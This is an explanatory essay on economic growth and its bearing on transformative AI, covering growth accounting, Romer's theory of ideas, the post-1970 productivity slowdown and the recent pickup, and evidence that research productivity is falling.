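# Will Economic Growth Continue, and What Slowing Growth and Innovation Mean for Transformative AI

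## What economic growth is and why it matters for advanced AI

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Growth in the richest countries slowed after about 1970, even though firms and governments employed more and more researchers, and many of those countries now have ageing populations. Some economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to end the slowdown by taking over much of the work of production and research, while others expect growth to stay slow because some essential tasks will be hard to automate. Growth also affects how much money companies and governments have to spend on chips, electricity and regulation for AI.

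### Output, productivity and the part nobody can account for

The usual measure of production is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists adjust GDP for inflation so that growth reflects more output, not just higher prices. The sum over all countries is gross world product (GWP). GDP per person is the common measure of living standards, though it doesn't show how income is distributed.

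Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP per person equals labour productivity multiplied by average hours worked per inhabitant, counting children and pensioners. If many workers retire at once, a country's labour productivity can therefore rise every year while its GDP per person grows little.

An hour of work can yield more because the worker has more or better equipment, or because somebody has found a better way of using the same workers and equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the second of these. It is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like. Growth accounting, the procedure for separating the parts, usually starts from an equation of this form:

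Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and in practice statisticians set it from capital's share of total costs. For small changes the equation turns into a sum:

growth of Y ≈ α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L + growth of A

Nobody observes A directly. Statisticians measure everything else and assign the remainder to it.

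The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) provides figures for a worked example, the United States in 2025. They cover private business outside farming, excluding government, non-profit organisations and households. Output grew by 2.6%, capital input by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%. The Bureau put combined input growth at 1.7%, which implies weights of roughly 0.38 on capital and 0.62 on labour.

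| Source of growth, 2025 | Growth of the input | Weight | Contribution to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.7% | 0.38 | 1.0 points |
| Labour | 1.1% | 0.62 | 0.7 points |
| TFP | – | – | 0.8 points |

The contributions add up to 2.5 points, a tenth of a point short of the total because of rounding. More than half of the growth in labour input came from changes in the workforce's mix of ages, education levels and sexes, and the rest came from extra hours.

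TFP is often used as a measure of technology, but it is only a rough one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that it also reflects efficiency gains, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. A company that closes a badly run plant and moves the staff to a good one raises TFP without inventing anything. Errors in measuring hours or machines also affect TFP. In March 2025 the Bureau estimated that TFP in private business grew 1.3% in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) corrected this to 1.5% that December, and its March 2026 release gives 1.6%. One year's TFP growth is therefore weak evidence about technology, and averages over a decade or more are a better guide.

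### Compound growth

Growth compounds, because each year's increase becomes part of the base for the next. At a growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 30 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 116 |
| 2% | 35 years | 181 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1,745 |
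| 30% | 2.6 years | about 262,000 |

At 2% annual growth, incomes double twice over a seventy-year life, while at 0.5% a single doubling takes about 140 years, longer than anyone lives. Modest differences in growth between countries also compound. *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, gives the example of two economies that start with equal incomes. If one grows two percentage points faster, it has twice the income of the other after 40 years.

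*Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website, includes a passage in which the economist Paul Romer works backwards from an income of $40,000 per person in the year 2000, assuming growth of 2% a year over the previous thousand years. Income in the year 1000 would have been a hundredth of a cent, too little to keep anyone alive. Growth must have been much slower for most of that time, so the rate is not fixed at 2%.

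Slower growth is different from falling output, which happens only when the growth rate is below zero. If growth drops from 2% to 0.5% a year, output still reaches a new record every year, but an economy that starts at 100 will be at 116 after 30 years instead of 181.

Total GDP grows at roughly the growth rate of GDP per person plus that of the population. If GDP per person rises by 1% a year while the population shrinks by 1.5%, total GDP falls by about 0.5% a year, even though the average person gets richer. GDP per person is the right measure of living standards, but total GDP matters more for whether a country can afford a very expensive project.

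### Why ideas can sustain growth and machines cannot

Suppose a country tries to grow by giving each worker more machines. With the capital weight of 0.38 from the example above, ten times as much capital per worker raises output per worker only 2.4 times, but wear and tear rises tenfold. Eventually the country spends everything it saves on replacing worn-out equipment, and output per worker stops rising. Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that, because of this limit, lasting growth in output per worker requires technological progress, which his model took as given.

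Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, supplied the missing theory, in which firms create technology in pursuit of profit and ideas can sustain growth because they are non-rival. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, as with a machine or an hour of a surgeon's time. Any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a survey of this work, contrasts a computer with the code of the first spreadsheet. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code can make any number of workers more productive. Jones also cites one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Once someone had worked out the right proportions of salts, sugar and water for treating a child with diarrhoea, the recipe could save every such child, however many parents used it.

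Skills are a kind of knowledge, but they are rival. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's ability is lost when they die. A trained AI model is more like the spreadsheet, because its developer can copy it at trivial cost. The chips that run each copy, however, are as rival as any other machine.

Romer showed what follows for production with the example of a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need a second design. Now suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time, to 20,000 hours, and had got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With every input doubled, it would produce three times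 the original storage capacity. In symbols, with A for ideas, X for all the rival inputs and λ for any number above 1:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), but F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

Doubling the rival inputs doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it.

Income per person depends on the number of machines per person and the total stock of ideas, because workers have to divide machines among themselves but can all use the same idea. Adding more capital per worker brings diminishing returns, but researchers can keep adding to the stock of ideas. Non-rivalry therefore makes lasting growth possible, but it doesn't guarantee any particular speed. How fast the stock of ideas grows depends on the ideas production function, the equation that gives the growth of technology from research effort and the existing level of technology.

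Non-rivalry also raises the question of who will pay for an invention that everyone can use. Romer answered that ideas are partly excludable, because patents, secrecy or encryption can keep others from using them for a while. The inventor can then charge more than the cost of production and recover the cost of the research. Inventors still capture only part of the benefit, so the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that unregulated markets tend to produce too little research. It also notes that later work has found cases of too much.

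Growth can slow even when invention does not. Suppose the level of technology is 100 and inventors add 2 units a year, which is 2% growth. Once the level reaches 200, the same 2 units are only 1% growth. To keep growth at 2%, inventors would have to add more units every year. Invention can also slow while growth holds up for a time, because firms are still adopting older ideas. *Draft for comment* argues that ideas can become harder to find without growth stopping, because research effort can also grow.

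### Transformative AI and explosive growth

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which would do:

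- AI that could fill every role of human scientists in developing a technology that itself brings about such a transition.
- AI that could do, at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages as of 2016.
- A technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

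Transformative AI is defined by its effects, unlike artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can) and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond human ability in nearly every domain). A system that was superb at a few kinds of science and poor at everything else could still qualify as transformative.

The bar for transformative AI is higher than many readers assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that people confused the term with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains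 the fair objection that it is far from obvious what would make an advance in AI "comparable" to the first industrial revolution.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition that is easier to check. She defined transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product to grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Her definition is more precise than Karnofsky's, but it excludes AI that remakes warfare or surveillance without raising output much, which his would include. So an economic argument against growth of 20–30% is an argument against transformative AI only in Cotra's sense.

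"Explosive growth" has two meanings. Forecasters usually mean world output growing by more than 30% a year, the threshold Tom Davidson used in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, so a steady 35% would count. In growth models, the phrase means a growth rate that keeps rising, even if it has so far risen only from 1% to 2% to 3%.

If an economy starts out growing at 2% a year and its growth rate doubles each time its output doubles, the first doubling takes about 35 years, and under continuous compounding each later one takes half as long as the one before. The endless series of doublings adds up to about 70 years, at which point output in the model is infinite. No physical economy can do that, so the model must break down before then, and the useful question is how far growth would get first.

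### How AI and growth affect each other

AI can enter the growth-accounting equation in more than one place. Software that does a clerk's work acts as additional labour, which a company can expand by buying computers instead of hiring. AI that does research raises A, and because ideas are non-rival, everyone who uses them gains. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes a loop that could result, in which more ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. Whether the loop would speed up or die out depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much of the work AI can take over. Davidson found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

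Growth also affects AI. Developers pay for chips, data centres and staff with revenue and investors' money, both of which depend on the economy's current income and expected growth. Governments fund inspectors, courts and safety research largely by taxing that income. A poorer or slower-growing world might therefore build advanced AI later, leaving more time to prepare, but it might also have less money and less capable institutions.

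## How fast economies have grown, from early history to late 2026

For most of history, output grew only slightly faster than population, so the average person got hardly any richer. In *Contours of the World Economy* (2007), the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person was no higher in the year 1000 than in the year 1, and then grew by about 0.05% a year until 1820. At that rate, income takes about 1,400 years to double. The early figures are partly guesswork, because Maddison had no income data for many poor regions. He assumed incomes there were at or near $400 a year in 1990 prices, which he took to be bare subsistence.

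Growth stayed slow well into Britain's industrial revolution. In *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts and Harley (1992) estimate that national income per head grew about 0.5% a year between 1801 and 1831, although cotton mills and steam engines had been running for decades. The new machines had transformed only a few industries, which were still a small part of the economy. Maddison estimates that world GDP per head grew 0.5% a year in 1820–1870 and 1.3% in 1870–1913. Two world wars and a depression held the average to 0.9% in 1913–1950. Growth then rose to 2.9% in 1950–1973 and fell to 1.6% in 1973–2003.

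Growth in the United States has been much steadier. GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, according to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, and at that rate income grows roughly twentyfold in 150 years. Economists pay special attention to the American record because the country has been at or near the technological frontier for most of that time. Growth at the frontier depends much more on new ideas than growth in poorer countries, which can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented.

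### The slowdown after 1970 and the revival of 1995–2004

American GDP per person has grown steadily, but growth in labour productivity slowed sharply after 1970. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, calculated in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that output per hour grew by 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only 1.6% between 1970 and 2014. Growth in GDP per person fell less, from 2.4% to 1.8%, because of changes in hours worked. Before 1970, Americans took part of their gains as shorter working weeks, and hours per inhabitant fell by 0.4% a year. After 1970, hours per inhabitant rose slightly as women entered paid work in large numbers, a one-time shift that made up for some of the lost productivity growth.

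The table shows Gordon's long periods alongside shorter ones from *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), by Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago. The last two rows are Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by The Tribune (2026).

| Period | Yearly growth of US output per hour | Coverage and source |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | Whole economy, Gordon |
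| 1920–1970 | 2.8% | Whole economy, Gordon |
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | Business outside farming, Syverson |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | Business outside farming, Syverson |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | Business outside farming, Syverson |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | Business outside farming, Syverson |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | Business outside farming, The Tribune |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | Business outside farming, The Tribune |

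The revival of 1995–2004 owed much to computers. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) traced a large part of the faster growth in the late 1990s to the production of information technology and to other industries' investment in it. *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald, 2015) dated the new slowdown to about 2004 and found it concentrated in industries that made computers or used them heavily. The financial crisis of 2008 therefore can't have started the slowdown, though it may have made the following years worse.

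Growth in Western Europe and Japan slowed from much higher rates than in the United States. Maddison's earlier book, *The World Economy* (2001), puts growth in output per hour between 1950 and 1973 at 4.8% a year in Western Europe and 7.7% in Japan, against 2.8% in the United States. From 1973 to 1998, the rate fell to 2.3% in Western Europe and 3.0% in Japan. Both had been rebuilding after the war and adopting American methods, and growth from those sources was bound to shrink as they caught up.

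Europe then missed the computer revival. In *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer found that annual growth in output per hour rose from 1.2% in 1973–1995 to 2.3% in 1995–2006 in the United States, but fell from 2.4% to 1.5% in the fifteen countries then in the European Union. Mario Draghi's report to the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), put European labour productivity at 95% of the American level in 1995 and below 80% by the 2020s. Japan also had weak growth before 2019. Because so many countries slowed after 1973, American causes alone can't explain that decade's slowdown. The later gap between Europe and the United States is harder to blame on a shortage of inventions, since European firms could buy the same computers.

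### The pickup since 2019

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published preliminary third-quarter figures on 5 November 2026. The Tribune reported that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours up only 0.1%. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

The Bureau usually revises its first estimate about a month later. *Economic Weekly December 4, 2026* (McBride, 2026) lists no productivity revision for the week of 7 to 11 December, so the 3.6% is best treated as provisional. It also reports annualised GDP growth of 4.3% in the third quarter, after 2.2% in the second, so output growth was unusually strong across the economy.

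One quarter's productivity growth is a poor guide to the trend, partly because annualising the figure magnifies measurement errors. An annualised rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so the 3.6% represents a rise of about 0.9% in three months. If the Bureau has overestimated the quarter's output by 0.2%, the annualised rate is too high by about 0.8 percentage points. Hours are also hard to count, because they include the work of owners and unpaid family members as well as employees (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

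Recent figures show swings and revisions of this size. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* reported productivity growth of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 and cautioned against reading much into any single quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised that figure to 5.2% in March 2026. Two quarters later, growth was close to zero. According to Quartz (2026), the Bureau first put growth for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%, then cut it to 0.3%, mainly because output had grown less than it first estimated. The Bureau also raised the second quarter's figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

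The average since late 2019 is better evidence. Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year over that period, against 1.5% in 2007–2019, and is now nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier pace. Starting before the pandemic also helps, because layoffs among low-paid workers in 2020 temporarily raised average productivity without making anyone more productive. Yet even this average is sensitive to revisions. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which, together with a gain in the fourth quarter of 2025, raised the average from 2.0% to 2.2%.

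The comparison also sets a complete business cycle, which included a deep recession, against one that has not ended. The pickup looks real, however much AI contributed to it, but it is smaller and has so far been shorter than the revival of 1995–2004.

### Three explanations for the slowdown

Gordon's explanation is that people could introduce the inventions behind the best years only once, and after that could only improve them. In 1870 most American households carried their own water and fuel and lit their rooms with flames. Over the next seventy years, electricity, running water, sewers, the car and the telephone transformed daily life, above all in cities. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and airliners are no faster today. Gordon thinks computers changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and information. He also lists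 four "headwinds" that hold back incomes whatever inventors do: rising inequality, stalled progress in education, an ageing population and government debt.

Part of the evidence for this view is Gordon's finding that TFP grew about three times as fast in 1920–1970 as in the decades after 1970. Most of the great inventions date from before 1900, so he has to allow for a long delay before they raised productivity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) explains how such a delay can arise. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned factories around many small motors. David's account also gives a reason to doubt Gordon's pessimism, because weak growth may mean that firms are still learning to use a new technology.

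Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by about 1.2% a year until 2040. Growth since 2019 has been almost twice that. This counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because an earlier revival, which began in 1995, faded after about nine years.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, took a more hopeful view in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit" of free land, the main uses of a few great technologies, and many clever children who had not yet been sent to school. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 6% in 1900 to around 80% by the late 1960s, and a country can't repeat such a rise. But Cowen expected new science to supply easy gains again at some point, and he wanted society to give scientists more status to speed this up.

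Some parts of Cowen's argument match the timing of the productivity slowdown better than others. High-school completion levelled off around when the slowdown began, but free land had largely run out by about 1890, some eighty years earlier. Cowen also relied heavily on the weak growth of median family income after 1973, but this isn't a direct measure of invention because it depends on income distribution, family size and the choice of price index. His view is compatible with both the weak years and the recent pickup, which makes it hard to test.

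Dietrich Vollrath, of the University of Houston, used growth accounting to argue in *Fully Grown* (2020) that slower growth is mostly a result of success. American GDP per person grew by about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century and by about 1% a year from 2000 to 2016. He attributed roughly two thirds of the drop to slower growth in human capital, meaning how much people work and how skilled they are. Families had fewer children as living standards rose and women gained more control over their lives. The share of the population in work later fell as the large post-war generation retired. Schooling also expanded more slowly than before.

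Vollrath attributes a smaller part of the slowdown to the shift in spending from goods to services, where productivity is harder to raise. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If people divide their spending equally between the two, the average is 2%. As goods become cheaper, people spend the savings on health care, education and restaurants, and services rise to three quarters of spending. Average productivity growth then falls to 1.5%, although neither sector has slowed down.

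Vollrath's accounting works well for GDP per person after 2000, but it can't explain the slowdown of the 1970s. Retirement lowers output per person but doesn't directly lower output per hour, and in the 1970s the American workforce was growing quickly as women and the post-war generation took jobs. The population also didn't get younger after 2019, when productivity growth picked up. Ageing and the shift to services therefore slow growth but don't set a fixed limit on it.

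Gordon, Cowen and Vollrath disagree less than their titles suggest, because Gordon was mainly explaining output per hour over a century, Cowen median incomes since 1973, and Vollrath output per person since 2000. Gordon best explains why the middle of the twentieth century was so unusual, and Vollrath best explains the years just before the pandemic. Their real disagreement is about the future. Gordon's claim that nothing comparable will follow the great inventions is the weakest part of his case, because we can't infer from past inventions what people have yet to invent.

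### Whether the statistics miss digital gains

All three authors think the slowdown is real. Some economists and technology executives have replied that statisticians fail to count much of what the internet provides. A search engine, an online map or a video call may be worth a lot to its user, but GDP is based on market prices, and the user pays nothing.

Syverson tested this reply by working out how much output would have to be missing. Productivity grew by 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 and by 1.3% in the eleven years from 2005 to 2015. If the earlier pace had continued, output at the end would have been higher by a factor of

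(1.028 / 1.013)^11 ≈ 1.18

His own figure was 17%, or about $3 trillion of American GDP in 2015, which is more than $9,000 per person. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, statisticians would have to be missing about that much new value each year, on top of whatever they were already missing in 2004.

Syverson found this implausible for several reasons. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used more digital technology. Published estimates of the value of free online services fell far short of the $3 trillion in missing output. If that output had come from the digital industries, their true growth would have had to be several times the official figure. National income should equal GDP but was higher in the official statistics, which might have meant that firms were paying staff to make products they gave away. But this gap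 opened before the slowdown, and it coincided with unusually high profits rather than high wages.

The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered people money to give up digital services (*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*). The median price for a year without search engines was about $17,500. Multiplied by the number of users, that price would exceed the trillions of dollars in missing output that Syverson estimated.

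But these figures measure something different from GDP. People would also demand enormous sums to give up running water or antibiotics, and GDP never included that benefit either. Counting it for new goods but not for old ones would bias the comparison. Mismeasurement could explain away the slowdown only if it had got worse over time. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that errors for computers and software mattered at least as much in 1995–2004 as they did afterwards, so correcting them made the slowdown slightly larger. Digital services have made people better off in ways that GDP leaves out, but this does not account for most of the slowdown after 2004.

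### The argument from long-run acceleration

Growth of 2% a year looks normal for a rich economy over the past 150 years, but over the past 10,000 it looks like the latest stage of an acceleration. According to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the old pattern continued, the rate would rise tenfold again, to 30%, in a few decades.

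Michael Kremer gave a reason for the acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If each person has the same chance of a useful idea and everybody can use it, then twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast. Before the industrial era, better technology mostly fed more people and did not make each of them richer, so population grew in step with technology. Putting the two together, with P for population and k for a constant:

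growth rate of P = k × P, which gives P = 1 / (k × (T − t))

As the year t approaches the date T, the population becomes infinite. This is explosive growth in the modeller's sense.

Kremer found that population growth had risen with population for most of history. He also used a natural experiment, comparing five regions that rising seas separated when the last ice age ended: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. By about 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, the Americas had farming and cities, Australia and Tasmania had neither, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The match is striking, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

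In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson modeled world output as jumping between periods of steady growth based on hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this as weak evidence that another such period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single smooth curve to data going back to 10,000 BCE in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his equation, the growth rate rises with a power of output, and the extended curve reaches infinite output by 2047. Roodman treated the infinity as a sign that the economy may be less stable than it looks.

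In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve implied that population would be growing about 3.7% a year by 2000, but the actual rate was about 1.3%. On the predicted date, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

The curve failed because, from about 1880, richer people in the industrial countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced a matching increase in people and ideas. Growth in frontier GDP per person then settled near 2% a year. World output growth peaked in the decades after the Second World War and is now around 3%. Davidson argues that the break supports the underlying theory, since growth stopped accelerating after higher output stopped leading to faster population growth. Kremer had allowed for this by letting population growth fall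 in his model once incomes became high enough. On this reading, acceleration could return only if something else, such as machines that replace workers and researchers, did what population growth used to do.

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that growth estimates for most of the past 10,000 years are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. They fit about as well with long periods of slow growth and one exceptional change, the industrial revolution. If growth followed that second pattern, there is no smooth trend from which to predict when the next change will come.

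Davidson gives more weight to the 150-year record when forecasting the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasing weight to the longer record for more distant dates. The longer record is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at 2%, but it is a poor guide to when growth might speed up again. The years since 1880 suggest that a speed-up would require a new mechanism.

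## Why more researchers have not meant faster growth

The United States increased its research workforce about fivefold between 1950 and 1987, but its growth rate did not rise. If researchers produce the ideas behind growth, this increase should have made the economy grow faster. Economists explain the discrepancy with the ideas production function, which links the growth of technology to research effort.

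### The ideas production function

In its general form the equation is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort (roughly, the number of scientists), and α is a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If λ is lower, they produce ideas less than twice as fast, perhaps because rival laboratories race to make the same discovery.

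The exponent β is the diminishing-returns parameter. If β is 0, a fixed team of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage shrinks as technology advances. When β is 1, the team adds the same number of units each year, so going from 200 to 202 takes as much work as going from 100 to 102. If β is above 1, the number of units added each year also falls.

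Existing knowledge can lower β by giving researchers better tools and more to build on, but it can also raise β because earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries. The Roots of Progress essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* describes two other reasons for a high β. A new drug has to beat the best existing one to be worth selling, and a young scientist has to learn more before reaching the frontier of a field.

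Romer's 1990 model had a β of 0 and a λ of 1. He chose this form partly for convenience, and wrote that exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". The model implies that an engineer today is more productive than an equally able one a century ago, in proportion to the knowledge that has accumulated since. Romer left open whether research opportunities were running out, and said only evidence could settle the question.

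In 1995, the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987. In Romer's equation, five times as many researchers means five times the growth rate, so growth of 2% a year should have become 10%. It did not, so Jones added the exponent that Romer had left out.

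With a positive β, growth stays steady only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. The product S^λ × A^(−β) has to stay constant, which requires

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of S

In semi-endogenous growth models, technology grows steadily only if research effort keeps growing, whereas in Romer's model a constant number of researchers is enough.

### How to measure research productivity

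Several economists defended Romer's version against Jones by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of product. If researchers spread out over more products, the number working on each one may stay the same, and so may their productivity. National totals can't rule this out.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. It does this within single products and firms as well as for the whole economy. The working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains the method in detail.

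To find the effective number of researchers, they divided spending on research by the average income of men with at least four years of college. A laboratory that spends $20 million when such graduates earn $100,000 therefore counts as 200 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Dividing by wages matters because research spending rises with pay even when the number of researchers stays the same. If they had adjusted only for inflation, research productivity would appear to fall even in an economy that obeyed Romer's equation. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers if their employers pay them less.

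For computer chips, they measured progress by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treated this growth rate, about 35% a year with continuous compounding, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so with constant growth as the output, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Narrower and broader ways of counting the industry's research gave factors between 8 and 26.

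For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues compared TFP growth with national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books and films. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 of that fall. If growth had not slowed, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of 23 because of the increase in effort.

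The table gives the estimates in the 2017 version. The ranges for crops come from narrower and broader counts of the relevant research.

| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
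| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The published paper puts β for the whole economy at about 3.1.

The medical results vary more. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. For all cancers together, research productivity fell by 0.6% a year when measured against publications and by 5.7% when measured against trials. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder to find.

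The evidence from firms is broader but less precise. Among 469 listed American companies that the authors could follow across three decades, research productivity fell by an average factor of 9 and rose at only 12% of firms. The authors measured output by sales growth, which can change for many reasons besides invention. They also left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When they included such firms, with adjusted growth rates, they still found that research productivity fell by a factor of 6 to 8.

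### Why chips have a mild β

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is much smaller for chips because it measures the fall in research productivity per unit of technological advance rather than per year. In chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35% a year, which gives a β of 7/35, or 0.2. In the whole economy, it fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by only 1.5%, which gives a β above 3.

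Each time technology doubles, the research effort needed to keep the same growth rate rises by a factor of 2^β. This factor is 2^0.2 for chips, or about 15% more researchers, and 2^3.1 for the economy, or more than eight times as many. Chip technology doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and 21 successive increases of 15% compound to roughly the 18-fold rise in effort.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry advanced quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept adding researchers because so many industries wanted better chips. Each improvement cost more than the last but was still worth paying for.

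The next table shows how fast research effort must grow to keep technology growing at 2% a year, assuming that λ is 1.

| β | Required yearly growth of effort | Effort doubles every | Effort after 50 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | 0% | – | 100 |
| 0.2 (chips) | 0.4% | 175 years | 122 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 35 years | 269 |
| 3.1 (US economy) | 6.3% | 11 years | about 2,150 |

American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s. With a β of 3.1, that is enough for technology to grow by 4.3/3.1, or 1.4% a year, close to the actual average of 1.5%.

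Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of 1. A lower λ would reduce the estimate of β in the same proportion, so a λ of 0.75 would turn a β of 3.1 into about 2.3. The growth forecast would not change, because it depends only on the ratio of λ to β.

### What counts as an idea

The economy-wide β of 3.1 depends on several choices that critics dispute. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues first object to how Bloom and his colleagues define an idea. Under that definition, a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold, because the yearly increase in transistors was over a million times larger in 2014.

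"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also measures progress differently across its case studies. For medicine, it counts years of life gained rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. For crop yields, it uses percentage growth, even though they rose in a straight line too. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the case studies' results aren't comparable, and that the measured decline in research productivity mostly reflects the growth in the number of researchers, because the paper chose the measure by which progress looked steady.

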